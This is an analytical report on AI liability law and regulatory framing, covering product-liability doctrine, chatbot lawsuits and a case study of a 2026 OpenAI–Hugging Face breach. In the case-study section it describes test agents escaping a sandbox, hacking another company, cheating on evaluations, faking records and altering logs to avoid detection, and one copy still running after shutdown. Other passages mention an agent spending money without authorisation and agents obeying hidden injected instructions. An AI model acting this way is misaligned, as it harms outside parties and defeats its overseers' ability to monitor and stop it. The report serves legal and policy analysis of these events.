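| "Risk" as a set of tools | SB 53 and the RAISE Act require assessments and ban no model | The EU AI Act bans some uses, and the FRONTIER Act would allow emergency suspensions |
| Interests come first | New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases | The EU kept binding duties for large models although three powerful governments objected |
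| Existing agencies | New York charges and registers AI developers much as it does insurers | The FRONTIER Act's sponsors passed over an existing center for a new Under Secretary |
| Real properties of AI | Similar lists of catastrophic risks appear in American and European texts | Britain has the same AI systems as the EU but no compulsory incident reports |
| Path dependence | Both safety institutes survived a change of name and political mood | The EU added a second layer before its original product rules had taken effect |

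California, New York and Illinois share one definition of an incident because legislators copied it, so their laws are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. The FRONTIER Act borrows most of the same wording. Copying also weakens the case that the texts are similar because of AI's real properties, since a legislature can adopt its neighbour's definition without studying the technology.

Framing seems to predict what a law covers better than how strong it is or which agency is in charge. The texts that mention loss of control all include some duty concerning it, whereas the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which treat AI as a product, focus on failures in use. Which office receives the reports depends more on what offices a government already has than on framing.

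The closest matches between framing and institution appear in texts that have not become law. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit a technology its sponsors think nobody can control, and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have collected warnings before anyone was hurt. The laws in force were negotiated with governors, companies and other legislators, and they match less closely. If this pattern holds more widely, researchers would overestimate the influence of framing if they studied only bills, and might miss its early contribution if they studied only enacted laws.

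## Liability law and court cases: who pays under each framing

Legislators can describe AI however they like in an oversight law, but judges deciding who pays for an injury have to justify their decisions by earlier cases, most of which concern cars, chemicals, films and apps. Opposing lawyers often describe the same AI system differently, so their disputes can show whether the description affects the result.

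### One loss under different rules

Suppose the company that wrote the pharmacy's software sells it across the country, and there is a 1% chance that a fault will make it misread doses in many pharmacies at once and cause $100 million in losses. The expected loss is $1 million.

American judges often use the Learned Hand test to decide whether someone was negligent. As Herbosch (2025) explains in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, someone is negligent under this test only if preventing the harm would have cost less than the expected harm. For example, if a company's AI system has a 1% chance of a fault that would cause $100 million in harm, the expected harm is $1 million. If the precaution that would remove this risk costs $2 million, the company is not negligent for leaving it out. If the fault then occurs, the victims bear the $100 million loss themselves,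 whereas under strict liability the company would pay it.

Now suppose the engineers find a $0.5 million change, such as a check that flags unusually large doses, that cuts the chance of the loss to 0.4%. The expected loss falls by $0.6 million, from $1 million to $0.4 million. That is more than the change costs, so leaving it out is negligent. The omission may also make the design defective, because many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

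| What the company did | Precaution plus expected loss | Who bears the $100 million under negligence | Under design-defect law | Under strict liability for a dangerous activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 million | The company | Probably the company | The company |
| Made the $0.5 million change | $0.9 million | The victims | Probably the victims | The company |
| Took the $2 million precaution | $2 million | No loss occurs | No loss occurs | No loss occurs |

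The maker's product and created hazard framings give different results only in the second row, where the company took every precaution worth its cost and the loss happened anyway. If the company was careless, the choice between them makes little difference to who pays.

Under strict liability, the company still would not buy the $2 million precaution, since risking the loss would be cheaper. But strict liability could affect whether it sells the software at all. If the company expected a profit of $0.3 million after making the cheaper change, it would sell the software under negligence. Under strict liability it would also expect to pay $0.4 million in damages, so it would have to raise its price or give up the product.

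These calculations require knowing the probabilities. For a new AI system, nobody may know whether the chance of a disaster is 1% or 0.01%, and a jury deciding a negligence claim would have to judge the company's precautions without that figure.

### Europe's two directives

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats AI as its maker's product more fully than any American law does. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. The 1985 directive it replaces left unclear whether software was a product. The new one explicitly covers software, including AI systems, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

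An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is not a cost-benefit test. A patient might be entitled to expect pharmacy software not to multiply a dose by ten, even if its maker had made the $0.5 million change.

The directive also makes some claims easier to prove. A court must presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. According to one of the directive's explanatory paragraphs, a manufacturer remains liable when it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.

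A maker can still escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can restrict this defence. An AI company might use it after a model did something no researcher had seen before. The victim could reply that researchers had long known such models behave unpredictably. The outcome may depend on how narrowly the court defines the defect.

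The think tank interface expects the EU's product liability rules to apply to AI agents, but warns that it can be hard to decide whether the developer, the user or anyone else should be liable for harm that neither of them intended or reasonably foresaw.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, on the same day in September 2022. It would have covered claims based on fault, including claims against businesses that used AI carelessly. If a victim proved that a defendant had broken a relevant duty of care, a court could under certain conditions have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The proposal would have helped some people the Product Liability Directive leaves out, such as a job applicant who loses an opportunity because of a biased program but suffers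 no injury or property damage.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, and it formally did so that October. It said it foresaw no agreement on the proposal, but left open the possibility of a different one. Critics had argued that the proposal overlapped with the AI Act and the revised product rules. The announcement came as the US vice-president, JD Vance, was attacking European regulation at a summit in Paris. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied that American pressure had caused the Commission's retreat from technology rules and said the Commission wanted to help companies compete.

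The same institution proposed both directives on the same day and described AI in much the same way, so its framing of AI cannot explain why only one became law. A more likely explanation is that the Product Liability Directive updated a law every member state already had, while the other would have changed national rules on fault, which vary widely.

### The AI LEAD Act

US Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to MLex's *US Senators Hawley, Durbin introduce bill to classify AI systems as products* (2025), their announcement compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can then sue the maker.

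The US Senate's *AI LEAD Act* begins with a finding that AI systems are "products that shift decision-making power and responsibility away from humans". This describes AI both as a maker's product and as a machine acting without human control, but the rest of the bill holds the maker responsible. It defines a product's "design" to include "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not avoid a claim by showing that nobody had planned what the system did.

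The bill would let people sue a developer in four situations:

- The developer was careless in designing the system.
- It was careless in giving instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise.
- The system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it.

To win a claim for careless design, a plaintiff would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative existed, like the $0.5 million change. The fourth kind of claim could succeed even if the developer had "exercised all possible care". A court would still have to decide what makes an AI system defective, and the bill does not define the term for these claims. The company that had made the change would probably defeat the careless-design claim but might lose the fourth.

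Under the proposed AI LEAD Act, a business or person using an AI system would be liable as a developer only if they substantially modified it or intentionally misused it. A business could also be held liable in place of a developer that was bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the money from that developer. The bill covers financial loss and emotional distress as well as physical injury, a broader range of harm than the EU directive covers. According to WTFVote's tracking page, *AI LEAD Act*, the bill had not moved beyond the Senate Judiciary Committee by June 2026.

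### Is a chatbot a product?

American judges have had to answer this question without a federal definition. The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented characters and imitations of celebrities. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had business ties to it.

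In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides only whether it could support a claim, so the ruling did not establish that the app had caused Sewell's death.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Conway compared earlier cases. Courts had refused to treat the ideas in video games and Dungeons & Dragons books as products, but a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when an injured person claimed its design had distracted a driver.

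In her complaint, Garcia objected to sexual conversations and to what the characters had said about suicide. She also alleged that the app's design was defective because it did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. Conway held that the app counted as a product only for claims about flaws in the app itself, not for claims about the ideas or words it conveyed. She reasoned that the design defects had made the harmful conversations possible.

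Under this approach, the same app can be a product for one allegation and not for another. Even if the facts are identical, a strict liability claim has a better chance when the lawyer writes "the company failed to check his age" than "the chatbot said something terrible". The first describes a choice the company made, which a court can compare with an alternative.

The negligence claim did not depend on calling the app a product. The company said it owed Sewell no duty of care because it had no special relationship with him. Garcia replied that the company's control over the app was enough, but Conway found that Garcia had cited no authority for this. Conway relied instead on a Florida rule that people who create a foreseeable risk must take care to reduce it, provided they are "in a position to control the risk". In her view, the defendants had created such a risk by releasing the app,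 and they could control it.

This reasoning combines elements of the instrument and hazard framings, because the defendants had created a danger and could still reduce it. The negligence claim would have survived even if Conway had accepted that Character.AI was a service. Classifying it as a product affected how much Garcia would have to prove.

Conway also declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. The defendants then failed to get permission for an early appeal (McWaters and Stubblefield, *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law*, 2026), and the case later settled before an appeal court could consider the ruling (scenarica, *The Warning Label*). Other federal judges may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

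Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats the case as an extension of earlier lawsuits over addictive social media, in which judges also focused on how a platform works. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early victories like Garcia's may give plaintiffs false hope, but it also raises the possibility that their lawyers will "overrun and extinguish the AI industry".

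AI companies still contest the classification. In May 2026, Google asked a court to dismiss a father's claim over his son's suicide, arguing that product liability is not suited to a chatbot's changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). A California court is handling a group of lawsuits against OpenAI together under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The title reflects the plaintiffs' claims, not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product.

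### Defences that blame the user

A company that presents its system as the user's tool can argue that the user caused the harm. OpenAI has done this in lawsuits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT assisted or encouraged the attacker. OpenAI told the court that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

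These arguments suit the framing, but they also follow older law. A defendant is often not liable for harm caused by someone else's crime unless the defendant should have foreseen the crime. For example, a hardware shop is not normally liable for an assault with a hammer it sold. The plaintiffs therefore need facts that distinguish ChatGPT from a hammer, such as what ChatGPT told the attacker and whether OpenAI could have detected the danger during the conversation.

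A company can also blame the injured person. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI argued in November 2025 that the teenager's misuse and unauthorised use of ChatGPT had contributed to his death. In *Winters*, a case about medical information, a spokesperson pointed to terms of service that tell users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of medical guidance, according to scenarica. The AI LEAD Act would stop companies using such terms to limit their liability unreasonably, but warnings would still matter. Developers would have no duty to warn about dangers obvious to an ordinary user, although courts would presume that no danger was obvious to a child.

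Users sometimes deserve the blame. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a document containing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 because they had failed to check the citations and then stood by them. Herbosch would similarly hold a doctor responsible for treating a patient based only on a chatbot's analysis of symptoms. He thinks users should bear more responsibility the better they can understand the risk, so it makes little sense to blame the passenger of a self-driving car for a fault in its software.

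Courts can also divide the blame between the driver and the manufacturer. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to pay attention. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone. The jury assigned him 67% of the fault and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it to punish the company. The jury evidently saw Autopilot as both the driver's tool and Tesla's product.

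Dividing fault in this way can leave a victim without full compensation if the user has no money. The EU directive avoids this problem by making the manufacturer of a defective product liable for the victim's whole loss, even when someone else's action contributed to it. The manufacturer can pay less only if the victim, or someone for whom the victim is responsible, was at fault.

### The claim that AI acted on its own

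A company can also try to blame the AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong information about discounted fares. The Canadian tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the suggestion and ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, so it awarded the passenger several hundred dollars.

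Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Of the laws discussed here, it comes closest to directly regulating how AI is described. It doesn't make anyone strictly liable, and defendants can still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

An AI company can no longer argue in a California court that its agent acted alone, but under these exceptions it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Both arguments treat the harm as bad luck, but the foreseeability argument requires evidence about what the company knew and could have tested.

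AB 316 may also have changed little in practice. An AI has no legal personality and no money, so a court would have been unlikely to hold it responsible even without the law. The law's main effect may be on what jurors hear. In Nguyen and colleagues' mock trials, ruling out blame for the AI sometimes shifted that blame to users and victims. AB 316 does not specify who should take on the AI's share of the blame, so a company could benefit if its lawyers persuade a jury to blame the user.

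A pure outside-hazard rule would make the public pay. Neither the Air Canada case nor AB 316 does this, but Herbosch supports a limited version. Early users of a self-driving car pay for their own journeys, while the data from those journeys may later prevent accidents for everyone. Since neither the maker nor the user captures all of that benefit, Herbosch thinks there is a strong argument for society to bear some of the early risk. This would have a similar effect to the Price-Anderson cap on nuclear liability, but the reason is the technology's value, not a lack of control over it.

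### Treating AI like dynamite

The created hazard has a counterpart in the American legal category of abnormally dangerous, or ultrahazardous, activities, which carry strict liability. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that advanced AI belongs in this category.

Porcaro's argument for strict liability starts from AI companies' own statements that their models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and that safeguards will always be imperfect. If some danger to computer systems remains whatever anyone does, running the models resembles blasting with dynamite or handling nuclear waste. Strict liability would spare judges and jurors from having to decide what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months. It would also give companies a reason to invest in better safeguards.

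Under the proposal, an AI company may be only one of several creators of a hazard. Porcaro suggests that the business hosting a model and the person using it could be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could recover the full amount from either of them. If the user could not pay, the victim could still collect from the host.

Gabriel Weil argued for strict liability earlier, with catastrophes in mind. A company that caused a trillion-dollar disaster could not pay for it, and no court would exist to order payment after human extinction. Ordinary damages therefore give companies too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Weil proposes adding punitive damages when an AI causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

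Suppose each release of a certain kind of AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an uncompensable loss of $1 trillion, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a smaller accident through the same weakness. The expected uncompensable loss is $1 million per release. To make companies take that loss into account, a court would have to award an extra $1 billion in punitive damages for each smaller accident. Nobody has reliable estimates of these probabilities. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the compensation, so legislators would probably have to authorise such awards. Weil would also require AI companies to carry insurance.

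Porcaro acknowledges one obstacle to the ultrahazardous approach. Courts have traditionally identified ultrahazardous activities by their risk of physical harm, such as injury or property damage, but most cyberattacks cause financial loss or expose data. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, includes physical harm in its definition. An attack on a hospital's computers might qualify if patients were hurt, but the theft of a company's files probably would not. Porcaro thinks judges could stretch the doctrine or state legislatures could write a new rule.

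The *Restatement* also excludes activities in common use. More than a billion people use AI, so a court is unlikely to find chatbots in general abnormally dangerous. Testing a powerful model's hacking skills with its safeguards off is much less common and might still be found abnormally dangerous.

A further objection comes from *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), in which a toxic chemical leaked from a railway car near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to hold the company that shipped it strictly liable, mainly because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak. The court reasoned that when care can prevent an accident, negligence law already gives companies enough reason to be careful.

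This weakens Porcaro's main example, OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. He calls it a perfect case for strict liability because OpenAI tested an advanced model with few safeguards and did not realise for nearly a week that it was responsible. But those facts suggest better safeguards and closer monitoring might have helped, which points towards negligence. The strongest case for ultrahazardous liability would be an accident at a company that had taken every reasonable precaution.

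### Do AI agents need a category of their own?

When an AI agent causes harm, its own decisions come between a person's instruction and the harm. ARI's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) mentions OpenAI's experimental agent Operator, which reportedly spent someone's money without authorisation. The person who gave the instruction did not ask for the purchase, and no programmer wrote code ordering it.

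Herbosch argues that today's agents are much like ordinary products. Developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, and can include the cost of safety in the price, so they can usually prevent harm most cheaply. In a longer article, *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025), he criticises "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that a new technology needs new law because it is uniquely disruptive.

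Herbosch does want some adjustments. American law usually applies the strictest product liability to manufacturing defects, such as a faulty sensor, and a more forgiving test to design defects. Most AI errors come from training, so courts tend to regard them as design defects. Herbosch would treat badly flawed training data more like a manufacturing defect, which would make the developer liable without proof of carelessness.

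He would also borrow a rule from medical malpractice for uncertain causation. Suppose the pharmacy's software company left out a $0.2 million change that would have reduced the chance of the $100 million loss from 1% to 0.7%. The omission was negligent because the change would have reduced the expected loss by $0.3 million, more than it cost. But if the loss occurs, there is only a 30% chance that the change would have prevented it. A court that requires proof that the omission more likely than not caused the loss would award nothing, so the company would have no financial reason to make the change. Under the "loss of chance" rule, the victims would receive 30% of their loss, or $30 million. The company's expected liability for leaving out the change would then be 1% of $30 million, or $0.3 million, which is more than the $0.2 million cost of making it.

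Others think product law is inadequate for AI agents. *Liability Frameworks for Agentic AI Systems* discusses a safety audit of OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. The audit found that OpenClaw could misunderstand its user's intentions, obey hostile instructions hidden in what it read, and turn one mistake into a chain of failures. The paper proposes a new category, "High-Capability Agentic AI", with strict liability, mandatory records of what each agent does, and financial reserves like those banks must hold.

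The case for the new category is strongest where no single maker controls the agent, such as when a user runs one developer's open model inside another's software and gives it access to a third company's services. But the proposed records would be just as useful for deciding an ordinary negligence claim, because they could show who had the chance to stop the agent, so the need for better evidence does not by itself justify a new kind of liability.

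*Acting with AI* (2026) offers an intermediate approach. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan and act together, and on existing rules for people who jointly cause harm, but does not treat the AI as a full legal or moral partner. Under this approach, a court should consider who controlled and authorised the agent, who relied on it, whether the harm was foreseeable and how far the agent departed from its task. A user who told an agent to break into a bank would carry more responsibility than one who asked it to pay a bill. Judges already consider most of these factors, so the framework mainly helps them do so more systematically.

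Official reviews lean towards Herbosch's position. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a non-binding statement on harm from AI, and Singapore published a discussion paper on agents the same year. According to Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, both found that existing law, especially contract and negligence, may cover many cases involving agents but needs adapting. Herbosch limits his conclusion to current systems and accepts that larger reforms may become necessary if AI keeps advancing rapidly.

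### Do courts follow framings or doctrine?

So far, American judges seem to follow established doctrine more than any general view of AI. In *Garcia*, Conway asked whether particular complaints concerned an app's design and whether particular companies could reduce a specific risk. She did not have to decide whether humans can control AI. Her main authorities predated the dispute, and most did not involve chatbots.

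Legal doctrine still leaves room for framing because lawyers can choose which facts to emphasise. Garcia's strict liability claim survived because her complaint described the app's design as well as its conversations. In the Florida shooting cases, OpenAI's lawyers emphasise the attacker and the factual nature of the information he received. Each description leads towards different precedents, but the facts must support it.

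The evidence comes mostly from the early stages of lawsuits, and companies can settle before a jury or an appeals court decides the case. Companies have the most reason to settle cases they expect to lose, so the remaining rulings may misrepresent how strong the product argument is.

Established doctrine also contains older framings, so framing may have influenced AI liability decades before anyone sued over a chatbot. Judges who now examine an app's design for preventable dangers are using an approach that car-safety cases such as *Larsen v. General Motors* helped establish.

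Politicians describe AI in alarming terms more freely than judges do, but they don't always ask for unusual rules. In September 2026 Senator Hawley chaired a hearing entitled "Rogue AI", which suggests a machine beyond anyone's control. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that he summarised his preferred rule as "if you break it, you pay for it" and presented it as standard American law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking by those agents.

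A company's description of its own AI can create liability. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main accusation is that the company made unfounded claims that its products were safe. They also object to its description of ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". Iowa added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. For the deception claims, the states need to show that OpenAI's assurances were misleading, but the court does not have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its makers can fully control it. A company that reassures customers by calling its AI a safe and dependable tool may therefore have to defend that description in court.

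## One incident described in several ways: the OpenAI–Hugging Face breach of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had turned off some of the agents' usual safeguards. The agents got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and looked for the answers instead of solving the test. They obtained some of Hugging Face's internal data and credentials.

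The breach is useful for studying framing because many people described the same event at once, and officials began to respond within days. The usual dispute between maker and user also doesn't arise, because OpenAI both built and deployed the agents. The main remaining disagreement is whether OpenAI's staff could have controlled the agents.

Only a few dates bear on responsibility. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest timeline, based on OpenAI's own disclosures. (A different Nguyen led the mock-jury study.) On 26 May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission and did not shut anything down. At least two more alerts came before the break-in, and OpenAI let the evaluations continue. It disclosed its models' role on 21 July, shut down the research models on 23 July, and on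 29 July found one last copy still running.

### Too capable, a warning, or badly run

Some people were mainly impressed. OpenAI announced an "unprecedented cyber incident", and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, found it "quite mind-blowing" that the agents had done everything by themselves. On this account, the models were too capable for their environment to contain. Neither company asked for regulation. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that Delangue wanted defenders to have unrestricted models. The safeguards on leading American models had blocked his company's attempts to analyse the attack, so it used a Chinese model instead.

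Others saw the breach as a warning about losing control of AI. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), he asks what to expect from much more powerful models if nobody can contain a model like this one. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (CNAS, 2026), a think tank article, stresses that no human directed the intrusion and that making AI reliably follow human intentions is still an unsolved scientific problem.

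Many security specialists blamed OpenAI. Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, called the breach "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit systems in nuclear plants, told Booth that the environment was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems from the internet. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, lists OpenAI's choices: it built a system with these abilities, set the test's conditions and goals, and left the safeguards off.

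Accounts that blame the company treat AI as its maker's product, and most versions of the warning treat it as a created hazard. The admiring account is harder to classify. OpenAI never denied that the models were its own, but if their ability alone explains the breach, nobody seems to be at fault, much as with an outside hazard.

### Two objections to the "rogue AI" story

Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that admiration and alarm both lead to the wrong laws because both start from the machine's power. A kill switch is a remedy for a machine that is too powerful, but it would not stop a company from disabling its own safeguards or misconfiguring a test environment, or settle who owes Hugging Face compensation.

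Klonick would prefer compulsory incident reports, independent audits of how companies test and contain their models, security standards for those tests, and liability for harm to outsiders. Supporters of these measures only have to believe that AI companies, like other companies, sometimes cut corners, not that AI is about to escape human control.

Klonick gives two reasons for worrying about a wrong choice. The first is path dependence. Websites, for example, still show cookie notices that do little good, because agreeing on a replacement is much harder than starting from nothing. The second is criti-hype, since a story about a model too capable to contain could impress investors while OpenAI was preparing to go public. She does not claim that OpenAI staged the breach.

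Nguyen and colleagues also argue that a model's actions result from human decisions, even when it works for a long time without approval, because people set its goals and limits. They say that an investigator who starts by asking why the agents "went rogue" helps the company's defence by accepting its account of the event as new and unexpected. If the investigation starts on 26 May instead, it 
finds repeated warnings and repeated decisions to carry on.

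The difference could matter in court, because California bars companies from blaming an AI's autonomy but still lets them argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Nguyen and colleagues call OpenAI's lapses "AI model hazards", but they mean failures of ordinary safeguards that a company must answer for, so this report counts theirs as an instrument framing.

### Careless operation of a system that is hard to control

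The badly sealed environment explains how the agents got out but not why they tried, and OpenAI had not told them to attack another company. Models have cheated on other tests too. CNAS cites research by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, in which at least one in six of the leading models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, every leading model cheated or tried to.

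Klonick published her article on 29 July, before the main investigations appeared. The later evidence strengthened the arguments on both sides. Rep. Casar's office (2026) summarised it in a letter to OpenAI on 2 September. About 1,200 agents had coordinated their work on an improvised message board, and some 700 of them took part in the attack. Some faked records or tried to alter logs to avoid detection, and none alerted a human. Casar's office also criticised OpenAI for "improper sandboxing" and for letting the evaluations continue after each alert. Klonick was right that OpenAI had been careless, but carelessness does not explain why some agents tried to hide what they had done.

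Better containment would help, though perhaps not enough. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company patches each escape route it finds but cannot anticipate everything "a creative AI" might do. Khlaaf's comparison with nuclear plants is a good reply for tests, because a company can disconnect a test machine completely. It applies less well to the agents that companies sell, because customers want them to work on the internet.

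Nguyen and colleagues say there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. That is true if control means being able to switch them off, which OpenAI did once it decided to, but less convincing if it means keeping them within their instructions while they run. A company also has to notice a problem before it can switch anything off. The long delay here came from failing to understand the warnings or act on them, although the copy still running on 29 July suggests that a duty to maintain a working shutdown procedure might also have had some value.

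Safety researchers had predicted an event like this for years. Kahn and Forlini report that some thought governments wouldn't act until there was a "Three Mile Island for AI". The breach is evidence for the researchers' view that such systems are hard to control. But their warnings also gave OpenAI a reason to prepare, which makes it harder for the company to argue that the breach was unforeseeable. The argument for framing AI as a hazard thus strengthens the case that OpenAI was negligent.

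Some people accept both accounts. In NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, the computer scientist Justin Cappos explains that models pursue a goal by any available means unless trained not to, and that competition gives companies little reason to add safety controls voluntarily. In Public Citizen's open letter *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), dozens of groups trace the breach to OpenAI's decisions and also call it the future experts had warned about.

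The published evidence may encourage people to focus on the AI agents. The research groups METR and Redwood Research studied how the agents behaved, but their report did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well the company investigated. Outsiders therefore know more about what the agents did than about why managers let them continue.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. (Klonick has them unveiling it a day earlier.) Rep. Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents it as a response to the breach and to an earlier episode involving Anthropic. The main provisions of U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) are:

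- **Who it covers:** companies that offer AI systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. It counts only systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop.
- **What they must do:** keep the technical ability to suspend or shut down these systems, and report a serious incident within 15 days.
- **What the government could do:** after an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, including a shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime.
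- **Penalties:** up to $2 million a day for most violations, and up to $20 million a day for violating the bill's emergency provisions, for example by ignoring an order.

The bill's list of incidents reflects the hazard framing. It covers cases where a system resists shutdown, hides its actions from monitors or pursues a goal its developer did not intend, even if nobody gets hurt. But it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a structured test. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies, though the government could reply that the agents had left the test by the time they entered Hugging Face's systems.

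The bill might therefore not cover the breach that its sponsors cite. This supports Klonick's complaint that lawmakers chose the wrong remedy, though the problem is the exclusion rather than the kill switch itself, and Lieu and Moran could fix it by deleting a few words.

The Kill Switch Act drew support both from people who fear AI as a hazard and from people who see it as a useful instrument. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the risk of human extinction from AI, endorsed the bill as a step in the right direction. It also used the breach to renew its call for an international ban on superintelligence, comparing the most advanced models to biological weapons. Other supporters had more commercial reasons. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust agents their makers can stop.

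### Inquiries by states, senators and a consumer agency

On 3 August, attorneys general from 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* describes them all as Republican-leaning "red" states. The coalition suggested that OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the coalition also told the company to keep its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop this kind of testing until it could show that the tests were safe.

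Several states then opened their own investigations. Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, partly under the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to State AG Report's *Alabama AG Marshall Launches Investigation into OpenAI Data Breach*. California's subpoena is part of a wider inquiry into the cybersecurity risks of OpenAI's models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware sent its subpoena a year after approving OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit business.

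The Republican and Democratic leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked for a briefing in a letter that House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published on 31 July. On 10 August, 29 House members sent OpenAI 23 questions in a letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened a formal inquiry through the disaster-management subcommittee he chairs, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions. A separate letter from Sen. Blumenthal's office (2026) called for mandatory independent audits.

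On 14 October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, and its interest went beyond this breach.

Consumer law is an unusual way to address a break-in at a software company. The FTC and the states probably used it because they already had the power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. Their choice fits the theory that existing agencies describe AI in terms that suit their powers.

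### What the official documents call it

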